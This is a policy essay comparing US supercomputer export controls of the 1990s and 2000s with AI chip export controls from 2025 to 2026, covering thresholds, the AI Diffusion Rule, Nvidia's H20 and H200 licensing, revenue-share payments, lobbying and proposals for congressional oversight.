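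Clusters could only partly replace a supercomputer. The Livermore analysis found that they performed at most about a third as well as the best large machines built from many processors. Some problems also cannot be divided into parts that run at the same time. And clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer's software did. But GAO pointed out that India and China had plenty of inexpensive skilled labor, and at least one research center in India already had a cluster.

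MTOPS was also becoming a poor guide to the speed of single machines. It largely left out how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, and expected the gap to grow.

GAO collected a dozen proposals for fixing or replacing the system. One was to require a license only for machines fast enough to join the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers. That threshold would have risen automatically, much like an AI threshold tied to the largest training run. Another was to rate each machine at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding processors, which would have accounted for later upgrades. Neither would have stopped a buyer from linking computers that were each below the threshold.

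In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = sum of W × R for all the processors in the computer

R is a processor's peak speed, in trillions of additions and multiplications per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. A computer that peaks at one trillion operations per second would score 0.9 weighted teraflops if built from vector processors and 0.3 if built from other processors.

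The weights make sense as a response to clustering because they treat traditional supercomputers more strictly than machines built from common parts. In 2000 a Defense Department official was most concerned about computers that could solve military problems that clusters could not handle well. Industry experts estimated the whole market for such machines at around 300 a year, a manageable number to license. The President adopted the new formula in February 2006 and set a new threshold. But APP still rated individual computers, so buyers could continue to link machines that needed no license.

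### Two explanations for the loosening

Commerce argued that technology had overtaken the controls. It told GAO in 1998 that the old policy was a "relic of the Cold War", and that many military tasks could be done on computers whose spread nobody could prevent. The State Department similarly said in 2002 that clustering had made limits on supercomputer sales less effective.

GAO criticized officials for loosening the controls without working out what the machines could do for an adversary. The Stanford researchers were supposed to assess this for the 1996 changes, but they lacked the data and recommended that the government collect it. A former Defense official said the department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information about how other countries could use the computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce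 said this information played no part in the decision. The Energy Department finished a study of the question in June 1998, two and a half years after the rules changed. It found that China's nuclear program stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

GAO also disputed the claim that the machines could not be controlled. The Stanford researchers had offered no data to support this, and officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000. Foreign competition was also weak. American exporters could not name a single tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign company, according to GAO's companion report, *Export Controls* (1998). Commerce replied that foreign supply was the wrong test, because American machines spread easily through world markets.

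The later increases had similar problems. The White House justified the 1999 change by calling computers below the new thresholds "widely available" and therefore uncontrollable, but it defined neither term. Yet servers with eight Intel processors had only just come onto the market, and customers had to go back to the manufacturer to add a processor. In August 2000 the White House described just 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to the new threshold, although the 1997 act required it to address all of them. In comments quoted by IT World Canada, GAO called the 2002 increase "analytically weak" and apparently premature, partly because it relied on inadequate information from the computer industry. GAO was still dissatisfied with the final change, as the title of its 2006 report shows, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully*.

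The two explanations are compatible, and GAO accepted much of both. In 2000 it reported that clustering had made the controls ineffective and that the reasons for loosening them were inadequate. The remaining disagreement was over what the government should have to show before raising a threshold. Commerce thought it was enough to show that a control had stopped working, but the 1997 act also required an assessment of the danger. That assessment would have been useful even if the control could no longer be made to work, because the military might need other ways to respond, as GAO recommended.

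Commerce was probably right that the thresholds had to rise, given how fast ordinary computers were improving. The evidence for the specific thresholds and dates it chose is much weaker. Officials repeatedly asked which machines the industry was about to sell, but much less often asked which would help a foreign weapons program.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The notification results show that an agency can block most of the sales it objects to while formally denying very few, so a count of denials in the H200 records would be a poor measure of strictness. The Silicon Graphics case is also a reason to be wary of the uniformly low diversion ratings in those records.

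Clustering is a less serious problem for AI chip controls than it was for supercomputer controls. In the 1990s the strictest limits applied to complete computers, while buyers could get most of the processors inside them without a license. In 2000 a buyer could far exceed the threshold by networking ordinary computers. Current rules apply to the chip itself and take its performance density into account. A buyer could still link weaker chips, but would need nearly seven of Nvidia's H20s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of one H100.

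AI chips are also easier to track than 1990s servers, because most of them go into large data centers, while Intel's processors went into offices all over the world. But China is now a stronger competitor. In 1998 its own supercomputers lagged well behind American ones, and now Huawei makes AI chips in large numbers.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) would not work for AI chips, because it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, while AI mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H800, which has almost no 64-bit capacity, would have had a low APP rating.

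The danger has also changed since the 1990s, when many of the military tasks that worried officials needed a fixed amount of computing. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a claim that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Once an ordinary PC could do such a job, licensing faster machines would not prevent it. Controls on AI chips could fail in the same way if the concern is a particular harmful ability that keeps getting cheaper to produce. But if the aim is to keep a rival's best models behind American ones, the rival's access to the newest chips still matters after older chips have become common.

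The supercomputer record doesn't show whether looser controls harmed US security. None of these reports traces an improvement in a Russian or Chinese weapon to an American computer, but the government wasn't systematically collecting that information. It also never combined strict thresholds with a serious effort to control clustering, so there is no evidence of how well that would have worked.

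## How predictable each instrument has been

A company that wants to trade in AI chips needs to predict whether the rules cover its plans, how officials will decide any license application, and whether the same rules will still be in force when the chips are ready. A fixed threshold should make it clear whether the rules cover a trade, and often there is then no application to decide. But it doesn't protect companies from rule changes, which have been the biggest source of trouble since 2025.

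### A detailed rule for the whole world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an unusually elaborate attempt to control compute with fixed numbers. The United States already required licenses to export advanced chips to about 45 countries. The new rule extended that requirement to every country and sorted countries into three tiers, which the Washington think tank CSIS describes in detail in *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

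| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Up to 49,901 H100s per country, or the equivalent, through 2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

In tier 2 countries, orders of up to 1,699 H100s didn't count toward the country's cap. A company that met strict security requirements could get its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get a single authorization to build in tiers 1 and 2, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in tier 1 countries, including the United States. They could put no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country.

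The rule also covered model weights. The law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country would require a license. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

Most of the rule was easy to apply in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), so a buyer could work out that 49,901 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 of its later GB300s. The exemptions for consumer products were less clear. Tim Teter of Nvidia told Axios that they created a "legal morass", partly because the rule left terms about data center chips undefined. Officials also had to use judgment in approving individual companies, which required four departments to agree, and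 in assigning countries to tiers. CSIS could only guess that Poland and the Baltic states, all close allies, were in tier 2 because Washington doubted their export enforcement or saw them as places from which chips might be diverted.

### Planning for a rule that never applied

BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Sellers treated those 120 days as a chance to get the rule changed. "Thank heavens for the 120 days," Teter said. Even Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary who issued the rule, told reporters that the next administration might revise it.

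Lawyers were more cautious. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start preparing immediately, because the concerns behind the rule would also motivate Trump's officials. Some companies would have to make major changes. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably put it over the 7% limit unless it also expanded quickly in tier 1 countries. Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data center capacity by 2026.

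Allies left out of tier 1 objected. The European Commission complained on the day of the announcement that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. CSIS expected tier 2 governments to start by seeking promotion to tier 1, but warned that some might eventually band together to depend less on American technology. But the UAE, which had already needed licenses for any advanced chips, stood to gain a clear route to large purchases.

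On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters that had spent four months building compliance systems were worse off than those that had waited. On May 15, Trump announced in Abu Dhabi a large AI campus that American companies would help build, so the UAE did better by negotiating than it would have by planning around the cap.

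The replacement took much longer. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a new rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. Most of the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026. The rule that rescinded it also restored the license requirements for the earlier group of countries. Morrison Foerster notes that it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers. Over 22 months, a Malaysian buyer without American owners first needed no license, then faced a cap on paper, then faced neither a cap nor a license requirement, and finally needed a license.

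The general direction of policy was easier to predict than the text of the rules. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, written soon after the May 2025 announcement, warned companies not to assume that repeal meant broad loosening, and listed targeted controls on Southeast Asia among the possible replacements. The forecast was good, but it did not specify which countries would face controls or when.

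### The H20, from sale to license to sale

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the thresholds published in October 2023, so it could sell the chip to China without applying for a license. BIS can also impose a license requirement by writing to a company privately, and it used that power on the H20 in April 2025.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell the H20 to China |
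| April 14 | It adds that the requirement will last indefinitely |
| July 14 | Nvidia announces that officials have assured it of licenses |
| August | The first licenses arrive, with an expectation that the government will get a share of the revenue |
| December 8 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the faster H200 |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |

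The April letter came with no warning. NPR reported on the same day that the White House had dropped its plans to restrict the H20. The letter covered that chip and any other that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. In effect, it gave Nvidia a new threshold based on qualities that the published rule didn't measure.

Nvidia first told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. For the quarter that ended on April 27, it also reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the letter and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

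The July reversal recovered very little of this, so the losses are a fair measure of what the April letter cost. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, so the low sales don't show that American officials were still restricting the chip.

Nvidia relied on a fixed threshold for the H20, and officials overrode it. The case is usually described as an example of discretionary licensing, but the damage came from officials' discretion over what the rules covered, not from Nvidia misjudging how they would decide an application.

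The H200 is a better test of whether companies can foresee decisions. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported that before Trump's announcement, officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market in order to overwhelm Huawei. The announcement ruled out selling none but left quantities open. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported talk of a 75,000-chip limit per company that would also count AMD's MI325 chips. Alibaba was eventually approved for exactly 75,000 chips but Tencent for twice that, so a buyer that had planned around the reported cap might have been right or badly wrong.

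### Whether a license had been necessary all along

In 2026 officials disagreed about whether their own rules had, for the past year, required a license to ship the best AI chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries outside China, such as one in Malaysia.

The confusion came from moving one requirement. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces it step by step:

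1. From November 2023, exporters needed a license if they knew that a buyer anywhere had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
2. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for upper-tier chips only, into its new worldwide license requirement. The requirement for lower-tier chips stayed where it was.
3. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and didn't say whether that included the part it had moved.

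If it did, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license but needed one for weaker chips. Probably no one intended this, but the press release made no exception, and exporters could not be sure that one existed.

An anonymous memo dated May 29, 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened", described the problem and circulated quickly in Washington. Two days later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement was still in force and that BIS was still enforcing it. A BIS official told Bloomberg that the loophole had never existed. But Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some Trump officials and export lawyers thought shipments through the loophole had been legal until the guidance came out.

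Evidence supports both readings. Some companies had kept applying for licenses, including to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which suggests they believed the requirement still applied. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision that Congress's auditor published less than three weeks before the guidance, supports the other reading. It described the May 2025 announcement as a "blanket" policy that applied to everyone subject to the Diffusion Rule. GAO was deciding whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress (it should have) and had not been asked about Chinese subsidiaries. Still, it had consulted Commerce and read the announcement as the anonymous memo did.

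Nobody has established how many chips moved through the gap. Aaj TV's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes an industry source's estimate of hundreds of thousands, while Hawkins found it unclear whether there had been any such sales. Nvidia said it was not affected, because a separate letter from Commerce already required it to get a license. That private letter made the rules clear to Nvidia, but the published regulations left them unclear for the companies that build its chips into servers, which is how most of the chips reach customers.

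A wrong guess could be expensive because, as Hogan Lovells points out, the requirement in its new place applies even if the exporter doesn't know who the buyer's parent company is. Data centers that already had the chips were better off, because BIS let legitimate operators keep using them until further notice.

The same press release raised a similar doubt about the rule requiring chip factories to check that they were not making AI chips for Chinese front companies, because that rule relied on the Diffusion Rule for part of its legal force. BIS again denied that there was a gap, but a July letter to its head, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), described the loophole as still open. BIS tightened the factory rule in November.

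This dispute came from a complicated set of fixed rules, not from case-by-case licensing. The rules depended on one another, so switching off one put others in doubt.

### Whether uncertainty is useful

Some of this uncertainty may be useful, because companies that don't know where the limit is may stay well below it. When a threshold is published, an adversary and the companies that would like to supply it know exactly how far they can go. Nvidia, for example, designed the A800 and H20 to stay within US export thresholds.

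The economists Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that uncertain legal standards can make people either too cautious or not cautious enough. A small example with invented numbers shows the cautious case. Suppose a chip has to exceed a TPP of 1,400 to earn any profit, and its profit rises steadily with its speed above that. If the limit is known to be 2,400, the designer builds a chip just below it. If the limit could turn out to be anywhere from 1,600 to 2,400, with every value equally likely, then a chip of speed s has an expected profit proportional to

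(s − 1,400) × (2,400 − s) / 800

Expected profit is highest at a speed of 1,900. At that speed, the chip is about 21% slower, which is what the government wanted. But there is a 37.5% chance that the company can't sell it at all, and expected profit still falls by about 69%.

The example assumes that the company can't influence the limit and doesn't expect officials to relent, but neither assumption fits the H20 well. In August 2025, a month after the reversal, Trump said he might allow a reduced version of Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing one for China that would be faster than the H20. When a limit may rise as well as fall, a company can reasonably design a faster chip.

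Buyers also react to uncertainty, often by ordering sooner. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, when many people expected a ban. Fear of a ban can't explain all of those orders, because demand was also rising after DeepSeek's success. But buyers who don't know how long a permission will last have a reason to use it quickly, rather than stay well within the legal limit.

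The dispute over foreign subsidiaries exposes a different weakness, which is that unclear rules restrain the companies most worried about breaking them. A careful server maker would have applied for a license or turned down the sale, while a bolder one could have shipped the chips and cited the press release. If the industry source's estimate is roughly right, the ambiguity helped the buyers that the control was meant to exclude. It probably also made violations harder to punish, since an accused exporter could show that government officials had read the rule the same way.

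The best version of the argument makes a narrower claim, that the current rule should be clear but companies should have no doubt that officials will tighten it quickly if someone designs around it. BIS did roughly this in October 2023, when it brought the A800 and H800 chips under control. This approach depends on officials being known to only tighten controls, which was no longer the case after July 2025.

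Uncertainty may still help in bargaining. Jenner & Block expected that new chip restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade talks, and a government can offer to suspend a control only if it is free to do so. In September 2025, BIS extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50% stake. International Trade Insights (2025) recounts that the Trump administration agreed to suspend this Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. However, exporters and allies then have to assume that security rules may be traded away.

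### Letters, regulations and statutes

Whether a policy relied on a fixed rule or case-by-case review explains little about how long it lasted. The Affiliates Rule was exceptionally clear, but it was in force for only 42 days. The same bureau's threshold of 4,800 for a chip's processing speed, also a clear fixed rule, dates from October 2022 and survived the rewriting of 2023. Officials' judgment has been just as uneven. For more than three years, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's best chips could safely assume it would be refused, and then a presidential announcement changed the policy for the H200.

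How easily the government could change the policy explains more.

| Means of change | Example | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter | H20 license requirement, April 2025 | None | Officials promised licenses about three months later |
| Press release | End of enforcement of the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Two days before the deadline | 18 months passed before a regulation confirmed it |
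| Regulation | Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | None: it took effect a day before official publication | Suspended after six weeks |
| Statute | Notification of supercomputer sales, 1997 | Months of public debate in Congress | The House refused to repeal it in 2003, although President Clinton had recommended repeal |

In export control, a regulation is only slightly more predictable than a letter. Most American agencies have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from this requirement. BIS notes the exemption in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension by another two months and was published on the day the suspension was due to end. Even following BIS closely may not be enough to anticipate a rule. When BIS announced the November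 2026 rule, it stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS 2026).

How easily a rule can be changed only partly explains how predictable it is, because officials must also want to change it. They could have moved the 4,800 threshold at any time and didn't. They changed the supercomputer threshold often, but exporters could see each increase coming because it followed the speed of ordinary servers. The AI chip rules have been harder to predict because the people in charge disagreed about whether selling to China was a danger or an advantage, and each decision depended on who prevailed at the time.

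A statute would make such swings harder, but it might also keep an outdated rule in force, as the 1997 supercomputer act did. That act did include a sensible compromise, requiring a six-month wait before the notification threshold could be raised but not before it could be tightened. The same arrangement would suit AI chips fairly well, because advance notice of a stricter rule lets buyers stockpile, while notice of a looser one does little harm. It would not have prevented Nvidia's losses in April 2025, but it would have delayed the July reversal until January 2026, giving Congress and Nvidia's competitors time to respond.

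Such a law would still depend on the executive to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times.

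## Where lobbying pressure falls

Some of the swings in chip policy since 2025 followed companies' efforts to change it. Companies lobby under both instruments, but they lobby different people at different times. Under a fixed threshold they lobby whoever sets the number, while under licensing they can lobby over every application and over the review policy.

A higher threshold benefits every company that sells a product it frees from control, including companies that did not lobby for it. If ten similar companies would each gain $10 million, the change is worth $100 million to the industry, but no company acting alone would spend more than $10 million to get it, so they tend to lobby together. A license mainly benefits the company that holds it, so that company can justify spending up to the license's full value. This difference shrinks when a higher threshold mainly benefits one company.

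### The letter behind the 2002 increase

In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, asked the Commerce Department to raise the threshold for computers sold to tier 3 countries such as China, India and Russia. The threshold was then 85,000 MTOPS. In December President Bush sent Congress a justification for the increase, and in January 2002 he announced a new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS.

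The justification relied on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO, which was legally required to assess the change, traced the forecast to the industry. Company representatives had told Defense Department officials that these servers would soon flood the market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed the same.

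GAO contacted all ten companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, and company representatives cited a lack of software and customers. A market research firm had no record of any such server shipping in the first three months of the year. Unisys was the only one of the ten ready to benefit, and its director of government affairs was one of the coalition's two chairmen, though this doesn't prove that Unisys shaped the forecast.

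The threat from foreign competitors also looks exaggerated. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept their thresholds at 28,000 MTOPS, so raising the American threshold gave American exporters an advantage over foreign ones. Commerce received only 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and approved 15. For most buyers, then, the higher threshold removed the wait and the license conditions but hardly changed whether they could get a machine.

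Commerce could have checked the forecast with a foreign availability assessment, a formal study of whether buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere. Officials said they hadn't done one because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources. But Commerce did reject a similar claim from makers of chip manufacturing equipment, even though they produced evidence that foreign rivals were already selling to controlled destinations. The 2002 increase is therefore better evidence that Commerce checked claims poorly than that it gave industry whatever it wanted.

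Officials paid much less attention to military uses. Defense officials said the market and the limits of what the government could control determined the threshold. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the US military's own computing needs. The Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that a computer with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapons designers.

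### How Commerce and State replied

The Commerce Department rejected GAO's findings. It said its review had drawn on other departments, foreign governments and an industry advisory panel. It also said the coalition's letter was not the only reason for the review, because most Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. Commerce admitted that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but argued that mass-produced processors and clustering had spread the computing power anyway. GAO replied that the officials who prepared the justification had confirmed that the letter prompted it. Commerce gave GAO no documents to support the market analysis it said it had completed.

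The State Department agreed that the justification had gaps but thought its main conclusion was right. It said that most weapons design work could run on uncontrolled computers, although the work might take slightly longer. GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department study, which found that clusters did not match the performance of stand-alone machines and should not be used to justify removing controls on all classes of computer. Defense officials disagreed among themselves about this.

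State was probably right that the threshold had to rise eventually. But the President justified the increase with a claim about ten companies' products, not with clustering, and GAO could test that claim by asking the companies. Lobbying seems to have affected the timing most, and the early increase applied at once to every buyer in every tier 3 country.

### Nvidia and the President

Lobbying over the H20 and H200 was much more personal. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia during the negotiations, repeatedly met President Trump shortly before decisions about the company's chips.

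| Contact | What followed |
|---|---|
| Early April 2025: dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club | NPR reported that the White House had dropped plans to restrict the H20, but on the same day the government told Nvidia it needed a license |
| July 10: White House meeting | Four days later, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of H20 licenses |
| August 6: White House meeting | Two days later, BIS began issuing the licenses, according to the Financial Times |
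| December 3: meeting on export controls | Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 |

The sequence suggests that the meetings influenced the decisions, but it doesn't prove it. The April dinner did not prevent the license requirement, and a chief executive is likely to seek a meeting when a decision is already close. Officials had other reasons too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Huawei's progress influenced the H200 decision.

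Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told Congress that Huang drove the push to sell the H200 in China (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us", and estimated the market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year. By that estimate, raising the chance of a year's access by one percentage point would add about $1 billion in expected sales.

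Nvidia's officially reported lobbying costs were tiny by comparison, at $640,000 for 2024 and several million dollars for 2025, according to its federal disclosures. These disclosures are a poor guide to its influence because a company has to name an employee as a lobbyist only if the employee spends at least 20% of their working time for it on lobbying over a quarter. A few meetings with the President would fall far below that threshold, even if they mattered more than all the lobbying in the filing.

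### The 15% and 25% payments

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that for the H200 Trump first asked for 50%, Huang proposed 15% and Trump settled on 25% (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

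The H20 arrangement can't have raised much. Even if all of the roughly $50 million of H20 sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2025 went to China, 15% would be only $7.5 million. The H200 involves far more money. BIS approved nearly 580,000 H200s, and at $25,000 to $35,000 each, a 25% share would be $3.6 billion to $5.1 billion if Nvidia delivered them all. The same share of the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026 would be $600 million.

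Both payments face legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exported cargo because the amount depended on the cargo's value, not on the exporter's use of the harbor. A percentage of chip revenue is open to the same objection because it also depends on the value of the goods.

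A payment is hardly voluntary if a company can't get a license without it, so the companies' agreement to pay is a weak defense against the claim that they were charged a fee or tax. In August 2025 the White House press secretary said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the H20 deal. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected at least 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, and that the request could expose the company to litigation.

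The government collects the 25% on the H200 differently, as a duty when the chips enter the United States for testing. This is easier to defend legally, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. Critics can answer that the chips enter the country only because the license rule requires the test, and that the duty exempts chips meant for American data centers. Huang also described bargaining over a share of the proceeds in return for permission to sell, which helps the critics' case. But Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it would rather pay a quarter of the revenue than lose the sales.

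The payments also affect how officials judge applications, because each refusal costs the government money. Without the payments, officials could concentrate on the risk. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said of the 15% deal that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. Supporters could reasonably reply that a charge makes the chips less profitable to sell and gives the public a share of the gain, but that argument better supports a published charge that applies to every seller. A percentage that the President sets in conversation gives companies one more thing to lobby over, and it doesn't make any chip less dangerous.

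Some Republicans defended the sales by arguing that selling China a powerful but second-tier chip would keep it dependent on the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Huang testified that Trump had seen the sales as an opportunity for the country.

### Pressure on licensing staff

After the President allowed H200 sales, BIS still had to decide each application. In November 2026 The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. The report cited three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

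Asking staff to hurry is not improper in itself, since the procedure has deadlines. Overriding objections is more serious but could also be lawful, because the chair of the Operating Committee can decide against the other departments. Staff would break the procedure if they issued the license without taking the disagreement to that committee. The published accounts don't show which happened.

BIS has responded to criticism of its approvals by saying that several agencies take part in them. That is true of the procedure in general, but BIS could still have ignored those agencies in particular cases. The records the House released can't settle the matter either, because they end in May and the reported pressure came in the months before November.

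Other parts of the government sometimes push for tighter controls. The New Indian Express' *Bessent blames Lutnick’s Commerce Department for delay in curbing Nvidia chip flow* (2026) reports that on November 13 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for delaying curbs on the flow of Nvidia chips to China. Six days later, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, the government tightened the rules on renting and buying chips abroad. A company that has won over one department may therefore still lose, but only if another department is willing to oppose it and has the President's support.

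### What officials learn from companies

Officials can't regulate chips well without talking to the companies that make and buy them. Industry comments revealed that the 2022 chip rule didn't define "operation", and an industry advisory committee warned Commerce about clustering in 1999. Companies also know their customers, costs and future products better than BIS does.

Teter testified that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips, an unusually close form of contact. Evans reports that Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal for the government. Consulting buyers is useful because they know which security and screening requirements they can meet, but they also have an interest in requirements that are easy to satisfy. Teter also said he knew of no Nvidia checks inside China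 on where the shipped H200s had ended up, so the company could advise on the terms without knowing whether buyers were keeping to them.

GAO's work on the 2002 increase suggests a sensible way to use industry's knowledge. GAO asked each of the ten manufacturers separately about its own product and compared the answers with a market research firm's data, whereas Commerce had relied on the coalition's self-interested account of the whole market. Checking a company's claim against its competitors' answers works less well for chip licenses, because the main competitor, AMD, wants the same permission. Cloud companies, foreign governments and intelligence agencies would be better sources.

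### Notice to Congress

The best-known proposal for limiting officials' discretion is the AI Overwatch Act, which Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the draft would have required the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20. Congress would then have had 30 days to block the sale, much as it can with weapons exports.

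Congress could probably handle the volume, since BIS approved only 21 applications in the records up to May 2026. Blocking a sale would be harder, because Congress has to pass a resolution, which the President can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never blocked an arms sale in this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three. The threat of a resolution can still change a deal. In 1986 the Reagan administration removed Stinger missiles from a Saudi package to win votes, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding Reagan's veto.

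Notifying Congress would therefore rarely enable it to stop a sale that the President has personally negotiated. Lawmakers could make this check much stronger by requiring Congress to approve sales before they go ahead, but they would then themselves face intense lobbying over each sale.

By December 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act had become a different kind of control, one that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Senator Jim Banks had secured the bill's inclusion in the Senate's annual defense bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time,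 according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three of them to the defense package. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and the measure was not law.

A ban in a statute would take the decision about Blackwell chips away from the President and BIS while it lasted. Huang had told lawmakers that Nvidia would comply if the government asked for the same 25% on those chips, so another negotiated sale was possible. But companies could still lobby for a favorable definition of "Blackwell-class" and then for Congress to let the ban lapse. The bill's progress also depended on a few people, which made them natural targets for lobbying. A year earlier, congressional leaders had left another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defense package after Nvidia lobbied against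 it.

### Publication and written reasons

Congress could also require BIS to publish its decisions. Records released in November 2026 showed which Chinese companies had received approval and which suspicious buyers Nvidia had named. But they came out months after BIS had approved those sales, at a time the House committee chose. Regular publication would reveal patterns in BIS's decisions sooner and help companies predict how officials would judge their applications. BIS would have good reasons to withhold some details, such as prices and intelligence about a buyer, but it could still publish the chip model, quantity, buyer and result after a short delay.

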